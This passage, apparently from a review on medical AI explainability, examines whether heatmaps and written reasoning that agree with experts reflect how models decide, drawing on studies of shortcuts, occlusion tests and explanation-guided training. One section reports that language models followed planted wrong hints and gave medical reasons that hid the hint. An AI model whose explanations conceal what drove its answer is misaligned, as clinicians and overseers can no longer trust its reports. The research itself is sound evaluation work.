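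The results also varied by tumor type. For meningiomas, insertion got worse (0.96 to 0.90) and deletion got better (0.69 to 0.41), the opposite of the overall pattern. All of these results come from one random seed, and the overall insertion and deletion differences are smaller than the variation between the five groups of test patients. The safest reading is that faithfulness did not clearly change. The researchers also did not quantify how consistently the heatmaps moved with the images, although the additional goal rewarded this.

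Part of the pattern may come from the tests themselves. With standard training, meningiomas had the highest insertion and deletion scores, and pituitary tumors had the lowest (0.43 for insertion and 0.07 for deletion). This would happen if the network tended to classify a nearly blank image as a meningioma, whatever the heatmap showed. Carton and colleagues found a similar problem with text and corrected for it by measuring the model's output for an empty document.

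The pituitary tumors also show why more overlap doesn't necessarily make a heatmap a better explanation. Both networks identified these tumors with about 94% accuracy or better, but the hit rate was only 7% with standard training and 13% with the additional goal. Akter and colleagues cite earlier work showing that tumor type in this dataset can be predicted from information outside the tumor, such as which slice of the brain someone selected. If their network used the choice of slice, a heatmap that shifted toward the tumor would be a less accurate explanation of its decision.

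### Hiding regions without relying on a heatmap

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, applied the covering test described earlier to vision-language models that read chest X-rays. They recorded how much covering each square weakened the model's preference for its answer, and compared this with the model's attention weights, which developers often display as a heatmap.

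For versions of MedGemma, a medical vision-language model, the rank correlation between the attention on a square and the effect of hiding it was between −0.05 and −0.17, so attention was slightly lower where hiding a square mattered more. Fine-tuning the whole model raised the rate at which its attention hit radiologists' marks from 7% to 43% on one set of X-rays, but on another set the correlation with the effect of hiding squares went from −0.10 to −0.17. On a third set the correlations were slightly positive. Overall, the attention seems to have had little to do with what the answers depended on, even after it began to match radiologists' marks far more often.

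Another model, LLaVA-RAD, had a positive correlation of 0.14, but it gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time. Any heatmap for such a model highlights areas of an image that the model hardly uses, and a radiologist can't tell that from the heatmap.

The comparison with two conventional X-ray classifiers, which the study presents as a success, is less convincing. For one classifier, 21% of the heat fell inside the radiologists' marks, about the same share as for the best vision-language model.

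The CheXagent model does not expose its attention, so Sadanandan and Behzadan tested it without a heatmap. They hid the area inside the radiologist's box and compared the effect with hiding a random area of the same size. In one collection of X-rays, hiding the boxed area weakened the model's preference for its answer by 0.57 more than hiding a random area did, measured on the model's own scale. In another collection, the difference was 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. The model relied on the radiologists' regions in the first collection but apparently not in the second.

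### Removing the evidence that written reasoning cites

Written reasoning doesn't rely on an attribution method that could introduce errors. But a model's rationale can match human annotations without being more faithful than attribution scores, so we still have to ask whether agreement with experts shows how the model decided. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models on 100 medical exam questions. Newer versions have since replaced all three models.

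Each model answered a question in up to five steps and had to support every step with a phrase copied from the question. The researchers then replaced one quoted phrase at a time with a redaction marker and asked the question again. This removes the evidence that a step cites, though it is often described as removing the step itself. The model can write entirely new reasoning when it answers again.

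| | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps whose removal changed the answer | 10% | 12% | 11% |
| Accuracy before and after removal | 92%, 90% | 86%, 78% | 89%, 84% |
| Accuracy without a hint | 91% | 89% | 87% |
| Accuracy with a wrong hint | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Explanations that mentioned the wrong hint | 0% | 51% | 0% |
| Physicians' rating for logical consistency (1 to 5) | 4.10 | 4.06 | 4.02 |

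Removing a reasoning step changed the answer only about one time in ten, and it spoiled more answers than it corrected. Out of every 100 questions, GPT-5 got 92 right and 8 wrong. Removal spoiled 5% of the right answers and corrected 31% of the wrong ones, or about 4.6 spoiled and 2.5 corrected. The balance was the same for the other two models, and accuracy fell for all three. These counts don't support the claim by Afolabi and colleagues that removing steps improved answers more often than it harmed them, which they interpret as a sign that the reasoning was written to justify an answer already reached. Jiang and colleagues give a similar summary in their review.

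The 10% figure has the same problem as MedPAIR's Spurious Rate. The study describes no control in which the models answered an unchanged question twice.

### Adding a hint and looking for it in the explanation

In the hint test, the researcher doesn't have to decide what to remove. Instead, the researcher adds a hint that is likely to influence the answer and checks whether the explanation mentions it. Jiang and colleagues describe earlier work in which Turpin and colleagues steered models' answers with features that the explanations never mentioned.

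Afolabi and colleagues added a line to each exam question stating that a particular option was correct. When this hint was wrong, the models chose the hinted option 74% to 85% of the time. GPT-5 and Gemini gave medical reasons for the wrong answer and never mentioned the hint. Claude mentioned it in about half of its explanations, but was just as likely to follow it when it did (80%) as when it didn't. When the hint was right, Claude didn't mention it. The researchers searched for mentions with a list of phrases, so they may have missed subtle ones.

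This is stronger evidence of unfaithfulness than the removal test, because the researchers know that the hint changed the answer. It also has limits, because the prompt allowed only two to four sentences of reasoning and it isn't strange for a model to treat a stated answer as an instruction. But a referral letter that suggests a diagnosis could act as a hint in practice, and a physician who checked the resulting explanation against textbook criteria would find no mention of the letter.

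In another experiment, the cue had almost no effect. The researchers put the correct option in position B in three worked examples, then asked a question with the correct answer elsewhere. The models chose B only 1% or 2% of the time. They never mentioned the position in their explanations, but leaving it out was not misleading because it had so little influence on their answers.

### What a reader can judge from the text

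The study also had five physicians and ten laypeople rate the models' answers to 30 questions from a medical forum. The physicians gave all three models nearly the same score for logical consistency but scored them differently on medical accuracy (4.03 for GPT-5, 3.65 for Claude and 3.49 for Gemini) and completeness (4.19, 3.24 and 2.98). Laypeople found Gemini's answers the easiest to understand and GPT-5's the hardest, the reverse of the physicians' ranking for accuracy. Reliability was moderate in both groups, at about 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

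Afolabi and colleagues describe the physicians' ratings as assessments of faithfulness, but the physicians could judge only the text. Suppose two models write the same paragraph recommending the same drug, but only one of them followed a hint. Even a medical expert would have to give the two paragraphs the same rating, because the difference appears only when someone removes the hint and asks again. The physicians in this study rated short forum replies, not the exam reasoning that the other experiments tested, so their ratings also can't show whether they would have preferred more faithful reasoning.

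A reader can sometimes tell that an explanation is unfaithful. If the reasoning supports one drug but the answer is another, or an error disappears from one sentence to the next without comment, the text can't be a full account of how the model reached its answer. The physicians flagged such silent corrections in only 0.7% to 3.3% of their ratings. When the text is coherent, they can't tell from reading it whether it is faithful.

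### The study of clinical decision support

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, tested six models on 150 exam questions. Each model named three to five clinical concepts as having decided its answer, and the researchers then removed these from the question one at a time. The answer changed for only 23.3% of the concepts. This rate averaged 0.212 for correct answers and 0.398 for incorrect ones. They call this a correctness paradox and suggest that models often reach correct answers through shortcuts and add plausible reasons afterwards.

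Inconsistent answers to the same question may explain much of it. The researchers also asked each question ten times without changing it. The table's middle column, calculated from their consistency figures, shows how often a repeated answer differed from the model's most common one.

| Model | Answer differed when nothing was removed | Answer changed when a concept was removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 8% | 25% |
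| GLM-4.7 Flash | 17% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 8% | 33% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 9% | 13% |
| MedGemma | 4% | 23% |
| OpenBioLLM | 27% | 28% |

If the removal test used the same settings, chance variation could account for nearly all of OpenBioLLM's score and most of MiniMax's, but only a small part of MedGemma's. A model that guessed at random among five options would change its answer 80% of the time, so the score would make it look far more faithful than any of the six models.

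The same reasoning applies to the paradox. Models tend to be less certain when they are wrong, and uncertain answers change more easily. The scores were also lowest on questions most of the models answered correctly, which probably contained several clues to the answer.

It also isn't always clear what the researchers removed. In their worked example, GPT-4o mini lists DiGeorge syndrome among its concepts, and the researchers count it as having caused the answer. But the model inferred this diagnosis, and the question as printed doesn't mention it.

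### When an answer has more than one good reason

Removing one piece of evidence at a time can miss evidence that mattered. Suppose a case mentions both a positive sputum culture and a dense patch on the X-ray, and the model answers "pneumonia" if the case includes either one. Removing just one doesn't change the answer, because the other is still there. By this test, neither mattered, even though removing both changes the answer.

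Exam questions contain many such duplicates. In one of Afolabi and colleagues' examples, a baby has recurrent bacterial infections, silver hair and unusual white blood cells. After they redact "recurrent bacterial infections", the next sentence still includes the baby's several hospital stays for bacterial infections. They accept that removing one piece at a time gives only a lower limit on how much the cited evidence matters.

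A model may be right to keep its answer after a question is edited. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, edited medical questions, for example by changing "acute" to "chronic", negating a finding or altering the patient's age. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and considered the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so a faithful model should usually have kept its answer.

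The researchers therefore also checked whether the reasoning mentioned the edit. In 72.9% of cases, the reasoning didn't mention it and the answer stayed the same. Some of these were clear failures to track the question, as when the researchers changed acute mountain sickness to chronic mountain sickness and the model's reasoning was still about the acute form. But the 72.9% also includes changes to the patient's age or sex, and good reasoning can leave out an age that doesn't affect the answer.

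Xu, Gao and colleagues also tested the written reasoning directly. They shortened it, deleted steps or replaced a decisive word, and had the models continue from the altered version. Accuracy hardly changed, and the models did no worse when they answered without writing any reasoning. For these questions, the models could reach the answer without the written reasoning that supposedly led to it, although they could always see the question and work out the answer again. Most of the models were small by current standards, and the result may not carry over to harder problems that a model can't solve without intermediate steps.

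### Unnatural inputs and conflicting tests

Another objection is that altered inputs can be unnatural. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* measured how much this matters on breast MRI by comparing deletion scores (lower is better) for six attribution methods with the scores from removing patches in random order.

| How the researchers removed patches | Random order | Best method |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced with black | 0.355 | 0.346 (Gradient Attention Rollout) |
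| Replaced with white | 0.409 | 0.332 (Grad-CAM) |
| Replaced with the image's lowest intensity | 0.476 | 0.323 (Grad-CAM) |
| Excluded from the network's calculation | 0.512 | 0.336 (tie between the two) |

With black patches, the best method barely beat random order. The black was far outside the normal range of the images, so the model's confidence probably collapsed wherever a patch appeared. When the researchers excluded patches from the calculation instead, the best methods were clearly better than random. The choice of how to remove patches could therefore change a team's conclusion from no heatmap being faithful (first row) to two of them being quite good (last row).

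The results partly agree, since Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout were the top two in every row. The classifier was only 57% accurate, so the results may differ for a better one. But a faithfulness score means little without the removal method and the random baseline. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) similarly notes that tests on text each rely on their own assumptions, so conclusions can vary between tasks and models.

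These objections weaken many claims that particular explanations are unfaithful. But inferring how a model decided from its agreement with experts requires positive evidence that its explanation is faithful. If the tests are too unreliable to provide that evidence, the second premise remains unsupported.

### Restoring evidence that was really missing

Some studies can avoid artificial inputs. Kamalov (2026), in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, used the records of 307 people with mild cognitive impairment who had completed every test in the study. The task was to predict who would develop Alzheimer's dementia within 36 months. Kamalov withheld up to four expensive kinds of data, such as amyloid brain scans and spinal fluid results, then restored the patient's real results to see how the prediction changed.

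Between 12% and 23% of the total attribution went to results the model had never received, depending on how the system filled in the missing data. When all four kinds of data were missing, the share rose to between 28% and 45%. A neurologist would find an amyloid scan a sensible reason for a prediction about Alzheimer's disease, so an explanation that cites one could score well against expert criteria even though the patient had no scan.

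The system replaced each missing result with a substitute, such as an average, and used that number in its calculation. The attribution may therefore be strictly faithful to the calculation and still mislead a doctor about the patient.

Language models then turned the attributions into reports, which sometimes stated whether a missing test would change the prediction. Kamalov could check these statements by restoring the test result and seeing whether the prediction changed. At first, only 27% to 41% of the statements were correct. An automatic procedure that compared them with the predictive model's behavior raised this to 69% for three open language models and 99.9% for a commercial one. The check did not use experts' opinions of the reports.

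### How much a match is worth as evidence

Agreement with experts is still some evidence of how the model decided, and it is stronger evidence if the explanation would rarely match when the model relied on something else. Suppose a hospital thinks a classifier is equally likely to rely on the lesion or on a shortcut, and that the heatmap would cover the lesion 80% of the time if the classifier relied on the lesion. If the heatmap would also cover the lesion 60% of the time when the classifier relied on a shortcut, a match raises the probability that the classifier relies on the lesion from 50% to 57% (0.8/(0.8 + 0.6)). If that 60% were only 10%, a match would raise the probability to 89% (0.8/(0.8 + 0.1)).

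Researchers rarely measure that second rate. A network with random weights gives a rough estimate. By this estimate, a match would have given no evidence of how the model decided for half of the methods that Arun and colleagues tested on pneumonia images. A better estimate requires classifiers that use a known shortcut. Weina Jin and colleagues cite a test of this kind by Sun and colleagues on X-rays of enlarged hearts, in which two of six attribution methods were good at revealing the shortcut.

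More matches between heatmaps and expert annotations aren't necessarily stronger evidence. Hearts, for example, are nearly always in the same place, so a heatmap could match many annotations by highlighting that place every time. Matches are more informative when the lesion's position varies and the heatmap matches it better than the average annotation does.

Hiding the patch that the radiologist outlined is a more direct test of whether the classifier needs it than looking at the heatmap. A heatmap is more useful when it highlights something the radiologist did not mark, because that gives researchers another region to test.

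## What does it mean when an explanation disagrees with experts?

When a heatmap misses everything the radiologist outlined, the classifier may be at fault. But the attribution method may also have produced a bad map, the classifier may have found something real that radiologists don't know about, or the radiologist may have left something out of the outline. Each of these problems needs a different remedy, and a low score doesn't show which one occurred.

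### Four causes of the same low score

Suppose a classifier labels an X-ray "pneumonia" with a probability of 0.90. The radiologist outlined a cloudy patch low in the right lung, but the heatmap is brightest in a top corner of the image, where the hospital's marker overlaps the tip of the left lung.

| Cause | What is happening | What needs to change |
|---|---|---|
| Misreporting explanation | The classifier relies on the outlined patch, but the attribution method puts the heat elsewhere. | The attribution method |
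| Shortcut | The classifier relies on the marker, which is more common on X-rays of patients with pneumonia. | The training data |
| Unfamiliar signal | The classifier relies on a faint change in the lung tissue that accompanies pneumonia but that no radiologist has described. | Medical knowledge, if the signal holds up |
| Incomplete reference | The tip of the left lung contains a second patch, which the radiologist missed or didn't bother to outline. | The outline |

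IoU is 0 in every row, and scoring more X-rays wouldn't show which cause is responsible. A mismatch on hundreds of images is unlikely to come from occasional mistakes, but it could come from a classifier that uses the same marker every time or from radiologists who were instructed to outline only the largest patch in each image.

Shortcuts and unfamiliar signals are especially hard to tell apart because both predict the label in the data at hand, though experts wouldn't cite either. Measures like MedPAIR's Spurious Rate count both as faults. But an unfamiliar signal is related to the disease, as a subtle change in the tissue around a tumor would be, while a shortcut is not, like the choice of brain slice that can predict the tumor type in one MRI dataset.

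An incomplete expert reference can also make a model seem to rely on a shortcut. In *An automated COVID-19 triage pipeline using artificial intelligence based on chest radiographs* (2022), a radiologist had read 38 X-rays from patients who tested positive as normal, and a model flagged 17 of them. These images had no outlines to compare against, so any heatmap would count as a mismatch. The researchers took this as a sign that early disease is hard to see. That may be right, but a model could also flag such images because of how or where they were taken.

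### COVID-19 classifiers that learned the source of the image

Early in the pandemic, researchers published many classifiers that seemed to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays very accurately. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a classifier to find out what it had learned. As in the earlier work, the positive and negative images came from different places. The 408 positive X-rays came from publications and websites, and the 112,120 negative ones from a single US hospital. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

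The classifier did well on new images from the same sources but lost half its predictive performance on X-rays from Valencia, Spain. The researchers also trained classifiers on the Valencia images, where the positive and negative cases came from the same region. They expected fewer shortcuts, but performance again fell sharply on outside data.

A drop in performance at another hospital doesn't prove that a classifier used a shortcut, so DeGrave and colleagues tested other explanations. A large network might learn irrelevant details that a simpler model would ignore, so they tried two simpler models, which did no better. "Positive" might also have meant different things in the two datasets, since published X-rays tend to show visible disease, while the Valencia labels came from laboratory tests. But the performance gap remained when they counted a Valencia X-ray as positive only if a radiologist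 had noted signs of COVID-19.

The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted the letters that mark left and right, as well as arrows and notes that appeared only in the positive source. Other highlighted areas included the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart, where radiologists don't routinely look for COVID-19. The heatmaps alone weren't enough to determine what this meant, because in 2020 someone could have argued that the new virus affected the heart and diaphragm in ways nobody had described.

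The researchers then trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), a type of model that learns to produce realistic images, to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones and vice versa. The GAN made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, so the X-rays did contain signs of disease that a model could learn. But it also added or removed markers and changed the brightness of the image borders. The classifiers reliably assigned the altered images to the new class, so the changes must have included features that the classifiers relied on. Because the GAN changed lungs and markers together, however, this didn't show which features mattered.

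Editing one feature at a time gave a clearer answer. When the researchers swapped the left-right markers of a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative image, the marker typical of positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the other lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. Moving the collarbone area to the top of the image also raised the odds, which suggests that the classifiers used differences in how patients were positioned. The marker swap is the study's most convincing evidence because it left the lungs unchanged and used the random patches as a control.

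DeGrave and colleagues conclude that genuine signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the performance. Half of it disappeared on outside data, and some of the rest may have come from cues that work at both sites, such as the patient's sex, the direction of the X-ray beam and the patient's position. This is a reasonable inference, but not a measurement of how much each cue contributed. Because shortcuts can work at more than one site, a classifier can pass a test at a new hospital and still rely on them.

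### Knee pain that the standard grade missed

Radiologists grade knee osteoarthritis from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than white patients with the same grade. The extra pain could come from factors outside the knee, such as stress, or from damage inside the knee that the scale doesn't measure.

In 2021, researchers tested these possibilities by training a network to predict patients' reported pain from their X-rays. A network trained only to reproduce radiologists' grades would also miss whatever the grades miss. The researchers had data on 4,172 patients and reserved 1,295 of them for testing. The table shows the differences in pain on a 100-point scale and how much of each difference remained after adjusting for severity.

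| Groups compared | Difference in pain | After adjusting for the radiologists' grade | After adjusting for the network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9.7 (9% smaller) | 6.1 (43% smaller) |
| Lower and higher income | 4.2 | 3.5 (16% smaller) | 2.9 (32% smaller) |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 4.9 (8% smaller) | 3.7 (30% smaller) |

*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* (2026) describes a study by Hill and colleagues in which a network predicted from knee X-rays, with moderate accuracy, which patients avoided refried beans. Avoiding beans presumably doesn't change how a knee looks on an X-ray, so the network must have detected something else that varies with diet, possibly the patient's race or clinic.

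The pain researchers therefore ran several checks. The network's score still predicted pain after they adjusted for race, income and education, and its coefficient fell only from 0.94 to 0.83. Adjusting for 19 features that radiologists already record left the coefficient at 0.95, so the network had not simply reweighted familiar signs. They also trained the network on four of the study's five sites and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each site had been the test site. Across these tests, the score accounted for an average of 31% of the racial difference in pain, compared with 7% for the grade.

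When the researchers divided the score into five levels to match the grades, the score and the grade matched for 49% of knees. But the published heatmap, which shows how covering each region changed the prediction, was brightest around the joint, where a radiologist would also look. So an overlap score might have been high for a network that was using information radiologists don't record.

The researchers showed that knee X-rays contain information about pain that the standard grade misses, but they could not identify the features that the network used. The network's score explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade. The grade also fits the description of an incomplete reference, since it comes from decades-old research in white British populations.

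### Chess concepts that grandmasters could learn

Unfamiliar signals are simpler to look for in chess, because a move can prove good whatever experts think of it. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without learning from human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero's internal calculations for concepts that human players might not know.

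They represented each concept as a direction in the network's internal numbers, then filtered the concepts for novelty and teachability. For novelty, they kept concepts that were better described by patterns from AlphaZero's own games than by patterns from human games. For teachability, they checked whether a weaker network could learn the concept from example positions and then choose AlphaZero's moves more often in new positions.

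Under the novelty filter, disagreement with humans is a reason to keep a concept. Used alone, the filter could also keep meaningless patterns, since these are unfamiliar to humans too. The teachability filter makes this less likely, because learning a meaningless pattern shouldn't help a player find better moves.

Four top grandmasters then solved puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles. All four improved, although they did not learn every concept. With so few players, it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the concepts rather than from practice. But the result suggests a useful test for medicine. If specialists can learn an unfamiliar sign from examples and then make better predictions about new patients, the sign is probably more than a quirk of one model. They may be able to do this before anyone can describe the sign,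 and so before it could appear on a list of expert criteria.

### Recent medical signals

In 2026, a team led by Ziad Obermeyer of the University of California, Berkeley, described an unfamiliar sign on electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. According to Scientific American's *AI found a hidden heart-risk signal in 100-year-old ECG technology*, the team trained a network on Swedish records to predict sudden cardiac death. Among the 2.2% of patients it rated high risk, 7% a year died this way, compared with 4.6% of patients flagged by the standard ultrasound test.

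A second network gradually altered a low-risk patient's ECG until the first network rated it as high risk. Many of the changes were familiar to cardiologists, but a slight slurring of the signal from lead aVL was not. The first network's risk predictions held up in data from the United States and Taiwan, and MRI scans of some high-risk patients showed faint scarring that could explain the slurring. This is the best-supported of the recent cases, but it isn't fully confirmed. The tests in the United States and Taiwan assessed the network's overall prediction, which also draws on familiar features, and Obermeyer calls the link with scarring preliminary because there are no biopsies yet.

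The evidence for a new sign of Alzheimer's disease is much weaker. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, from January 2026, examines a model that detects the disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. The researchers expected the model to rely mainly on methylation (chemical marks on the DNA), but it relied mostly on fragment length. A simple classifier that used only fragment length had an AUC of 0.78 in a separate group of 25 people, compared with 0.55 for methylation. With so few people, the 95% confidence intervals were wide and overlapped (0.56 to 0.95 and 0.29 to 0.79). The researchers acknowledge that fragment length might reflect how the data were collected rather than the disease.

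Other signals have lost credibility. *The evaluation crisis in artificial intelligence‐driven computational biology* (2026) describes a model that seemed to predict lung cancer mutations from tissue images. Later analyses suggested that the model may have relied on confounding factors, or that the same samples may have been in both the training and test data.

### Finding the cause

Four checks can narrow down the cause of a mismatch. They are easiest to follow on the pneumonia X-ray with the hot top corner.

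1. **Test the explanation's faithfulness.** Cover the corner, then cover random areas of the same size for comparison. If the probability of pneumonia drops only from 0.90 to 0.88 in both cases, the heatmap has probably misreported the classifier. If covering the radiologist's patch then lowers it to 0.30, the classifier relied on the patch after all. If neither area matters alone, cover both.

2. **Alter the suspect feature.** Suppose covering the corner lowers the probability to 0.40. The corner contains both the marker and lung tissue, so replace only the marker with one from another hospital. If the probability falls to 0.45, the marker is responsible for most of the effect. If it stays at 0.89, the tissue is the better suspect.

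3. **Test on data from elsewhere.** If accuracy collapses at other hospitals, a shortcut becomes more likely, provided that "pneumonia" means the same thing there. It also helps to compare patients with and without pneumonia whose X-rays carry the same marker, since the marker can't separate them.

4. **Ask fresh experts.** Show the corner to radiologists who have seen neither the outline nor the heatmap, mixed with areas that the classifier ignored. Without those other areas, radiologists may find something simply because someone asked them to look. If they independently report a second patch, the original outline was incomplete.

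The table shows the results to expect if only one cause is at work.

| Cause | Covering the corner | Swapping the marker | Other hospitals | Fresh radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting explanation | Little effect | Little effect | Accuracy may hold | See nothing unusual |
| Shortcut (the marker) | Large effect | Large effect | Accuracy usually falls | See only the marker |
| Unfamiliar signal | Large effect | Little effect | Accuracy holds | See nothing unusual at first |
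| Incomplete reference | Large effect | Little effect | Accuracy holds | See a second patch |

Researchers can test a feature by swapping it only if they already suspect that it matters. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026) lists shortcuts found in earlier work, including the identity of the scanner, which predicted hip fracture labels perfectly in one case. Researchers can also test a dataset for shortcuts before they train a classifier on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) does this with networks that each detect one kind of cue. Image sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in COVIDx, an early public collection of COVID-19 X-rays, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. This kind of test can show that a cue is available, but it can't show whether a particular classifier uses it.

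*RoentMod* (2026) makes more realistic edits, adding signs of one disease to a normal X-ray so researchers can check whether a classifier's predictions for other diseases also rise.

When researchers don't suspect a particular shortcut, they can remove everything that experts consider relevant and test the model on what remains. *Mask of Truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2025) did this with classifiers for five chest conditions. Classifiers trained on full X-rays did better on images with the lungs removed than on images showing only the lungs. This strongly suggests shortcuts, but some of the conditions, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, are partly visible outside the lungs.

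Sourget and colleagues' second task, detecting glaucoma in photographs of the eye, shows that a shortcut can also lie inside the region that experts mark. The classifiers did well with only the optic disc visible (an AUC of 0.78) and poorly without it (0.58), as they should. But when the researchers enlarged the visible area only for healthy eyes or only for eyes with glaucoma, the AUC of the disc-only classifier rose to 1.0. The size of the disc alone is not a sign of glaucoma, so the classifier seems to have learned a misleading cue from the region that doctors examine.

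The four checks are weakest at confirming an unfamiliar signal, because an unsuspected shortcut present at every hospital would give the same results as a real signal. A claim of discovery therefore also needs evidence linking the feature to the disease, such as the scarring on the heart scans or, better still, biopsies.

### The cost of each mistake

If developers reject every model that disagrees with experts, they will sometimes reject one that has found something the experts missed. A team that required the knee network to match radiologists' grades would have discarded it, and patients whose pain the grades fail to explain would have lost the most. In a simulation that based eligibility for surgery on severe pain and severe disease on the X-ray, using the network's score instead of the radiologists' grade raised the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify from 11% to 22%.

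If developers instead treat disagreement as a sign of superhuman insight, they will accept models that rely on shortcuts. They are most tempted to do this when experts are known to struggle, as with early COVID-19 on X-rays, because it is easier to believe that the model detects something radiologists can't.

Shortcuts are probably much more common than discoveries, so it is risky to excuse a disagreement with experts by assuming that the model has found something new. Suppose that 90 of 100 faithful but surprising explanations reflect shortcuts and 10 reflect real signals. If 27 of the shortcuts and 8 of the real signals still work at a second hospital, only 8 of those 35, or 23%, are real. For a classifier that will diagnose patients, it is sensible to treat unexplained disagreement as a shortcut until there is good evidence against it. In research, where a false lead wastes time but doesn't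 harm a patient, the same disagreement is worth investigating.

The amount of evidence needed also depends on what a doctor would do with the result. Obermeyer suggests using the ECG network to choose patients for further tests, which doesn't require anyone to trust it. Sumeet Chugh, a cardiac arrest specialist not involved in the study, told Scientific American that much more research is needed before doctors use such findings to decide who should get an implanted defibrillator.

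## What happens when models and explanations are chosen for agreement with experts?

Developers can raise the agreement score by retraining the classifier to rely on the lesion, or by keeping it and switching to an explanation method whose heatmaps cover the lesion more often. If the pneumonia classifier relies on the hospital's marker, retraining may break that dependence, and the classifier may then work at other hospitals. Switching explanation methods would leave the dependence in place and make it harder for a radiologist to notice.

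When a network is trained to produce expert-like heatmaps, it can be hard to tell whether it has learned to reason like an expert or only to produce the heatmaps. In the October 2026 brain tumor study, better overlap did not clearly improve faithfulness.

### Penalizing what experts rule out

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, trained networks with annotations of what should not matter. Training adjusts a network to make a number called the loss as small as possible, and they added a term to it:

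loss = label error + λ₁ × Σ (A × g)² + λ₂ × Σ θ²

The label error is small when the network gives the correct label a high probability. In the second term, A is 1 for each part of the input that an annotator marked as irrelevant and 0 for every other part. The gradient g is how much the sum of the log probabilities of all the classes changes when a part of the input changes slightly. The third term is standard and keeps the network's learned numbers, θ, from growing too large. λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the second and third terms count.

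Suppose two classifiers both give "pneumonia" a probability of 0.90, and therefore have the same label error of 0.105 (the negative logarithm of 0.90). An annotator has flagged the hospital's marker as irrelevant. The gradient there is 0.02 for the first classifier and 0.001 for the second. With λ₁ at 1,000, the value used in most of the experiments, the penalty is 1,000 × 0.02² = 0.4 for the first and 1,000 × 0.001² = 0.001 for the second. Training therefore favors the second classifier, although both predict the label equally well.

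The penalty discourages the network from using irrelevant parts of the input but does not push it to use the relevant ones. Ross and colleagues chose this design because a confident network can properly have small gradients even on relevant parts, and nobody knows in advance how large those gradients should be.

They tested the method on handwritten digits with a small grey square added in one corner. The square's shade depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network was 99.6% accurate on the training images and 55% accurate on the test images, compared with 96% on digits without squares. When the annotations marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy returned to the level for digits without squares. Another dataset combined measurements of tumors with measurements of flowers. Removing the flower measurements from the test data cut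 an ordinary network's accuracy from 92% to 81%, but hardly affected a network trained with the penalty.

This is good evidence that the penalty changed what the networks relied on, because the square was no longer linked to the digit in the test images. But the researchers had planted the shortcuts themselves and knew exactly which pixels to mark, while a hospital may not know what its classifier is using.

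For that situation, they suggest training a network, marking the features it relied on most as irrelevant, and training again. Each round produces a network that relies on different features, and an expert picks the best one. On the digits, one repetition was enough to recover normal accuracy, though some later rounds produced networks that relied on the squares again.

The strength of the penalty is also hard to set. Developers normally tune it on held-out data, but if those data contain the same shortcut as the training data, tuning favors a network that relies on it. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the penalty is about as large as the label error. If λ₁ is much higher, the network ignores the labels and does no better than guessing. *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* reports that explanation quality depends on how strongly training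 enforces the explanations.

### When random guidance works just as well

An improvement after training on human reasons doesn't prove that the reasons caused it. In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) studied models that answer questions about photographs but often guess from the wording of the question. One benchmark exposes this guessing by using different common answers in the test data than in the training data. A standard model scored only 40.1% on it.

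Two methods, HINT and SCR, had raised that score by making models more sensitive to the regions people considered important. Shrestha and colleagues repeated the training with worse guidance.

| Regions the model learned to be sensitive to | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| Those that people considered important | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Those that people considered unimportant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random regions, the same throughout training | 48.1% | 49.1% |
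| Random regions, redrawn repeatedly | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The differences between rows are not statistically significant. A penalty that used no regions and pushed the scores of all answers toward zero reached 48.9%.

The researchers conclude that any such interference makes a model forget which answers were common in training. Consistent with this, human guidance lowered accuracy on the training data from 84.0% to 73.9% for HINT and 75.9% for SCR. It also lowered test accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3% on a related benchmark where the common answers are the same in training and testing.

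Human guidance made the models somewhat better at using the right regions, but 70% of HINT's correct answers and 80% of SCR's still depended most on a region outside the three that people considered most relevant.

The results probably differed from those with the digits because the shortcut was in a different place. The grey square was in the image, and the annotations covered it. The tendency to guess common answers came from the questions, so guidance about the photograph couldn't target it.

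Where annotators direct the penalty can affect which rule a network learns. In another of the 2017 experiments, two rules predicted the label, one based on the corners of a small colored grid and the other on its top row. Networks always learned the corner rule unless the annotations ruled out the corners. But Ross's team notes that penalizing every part of an input can by itself improve performance on new data. To show that gains come from radiologists' knowledge, a medical study therefore needs to compare their masks with random or deliberately wrong ones.

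### Do the gains carry over to other hospitals?

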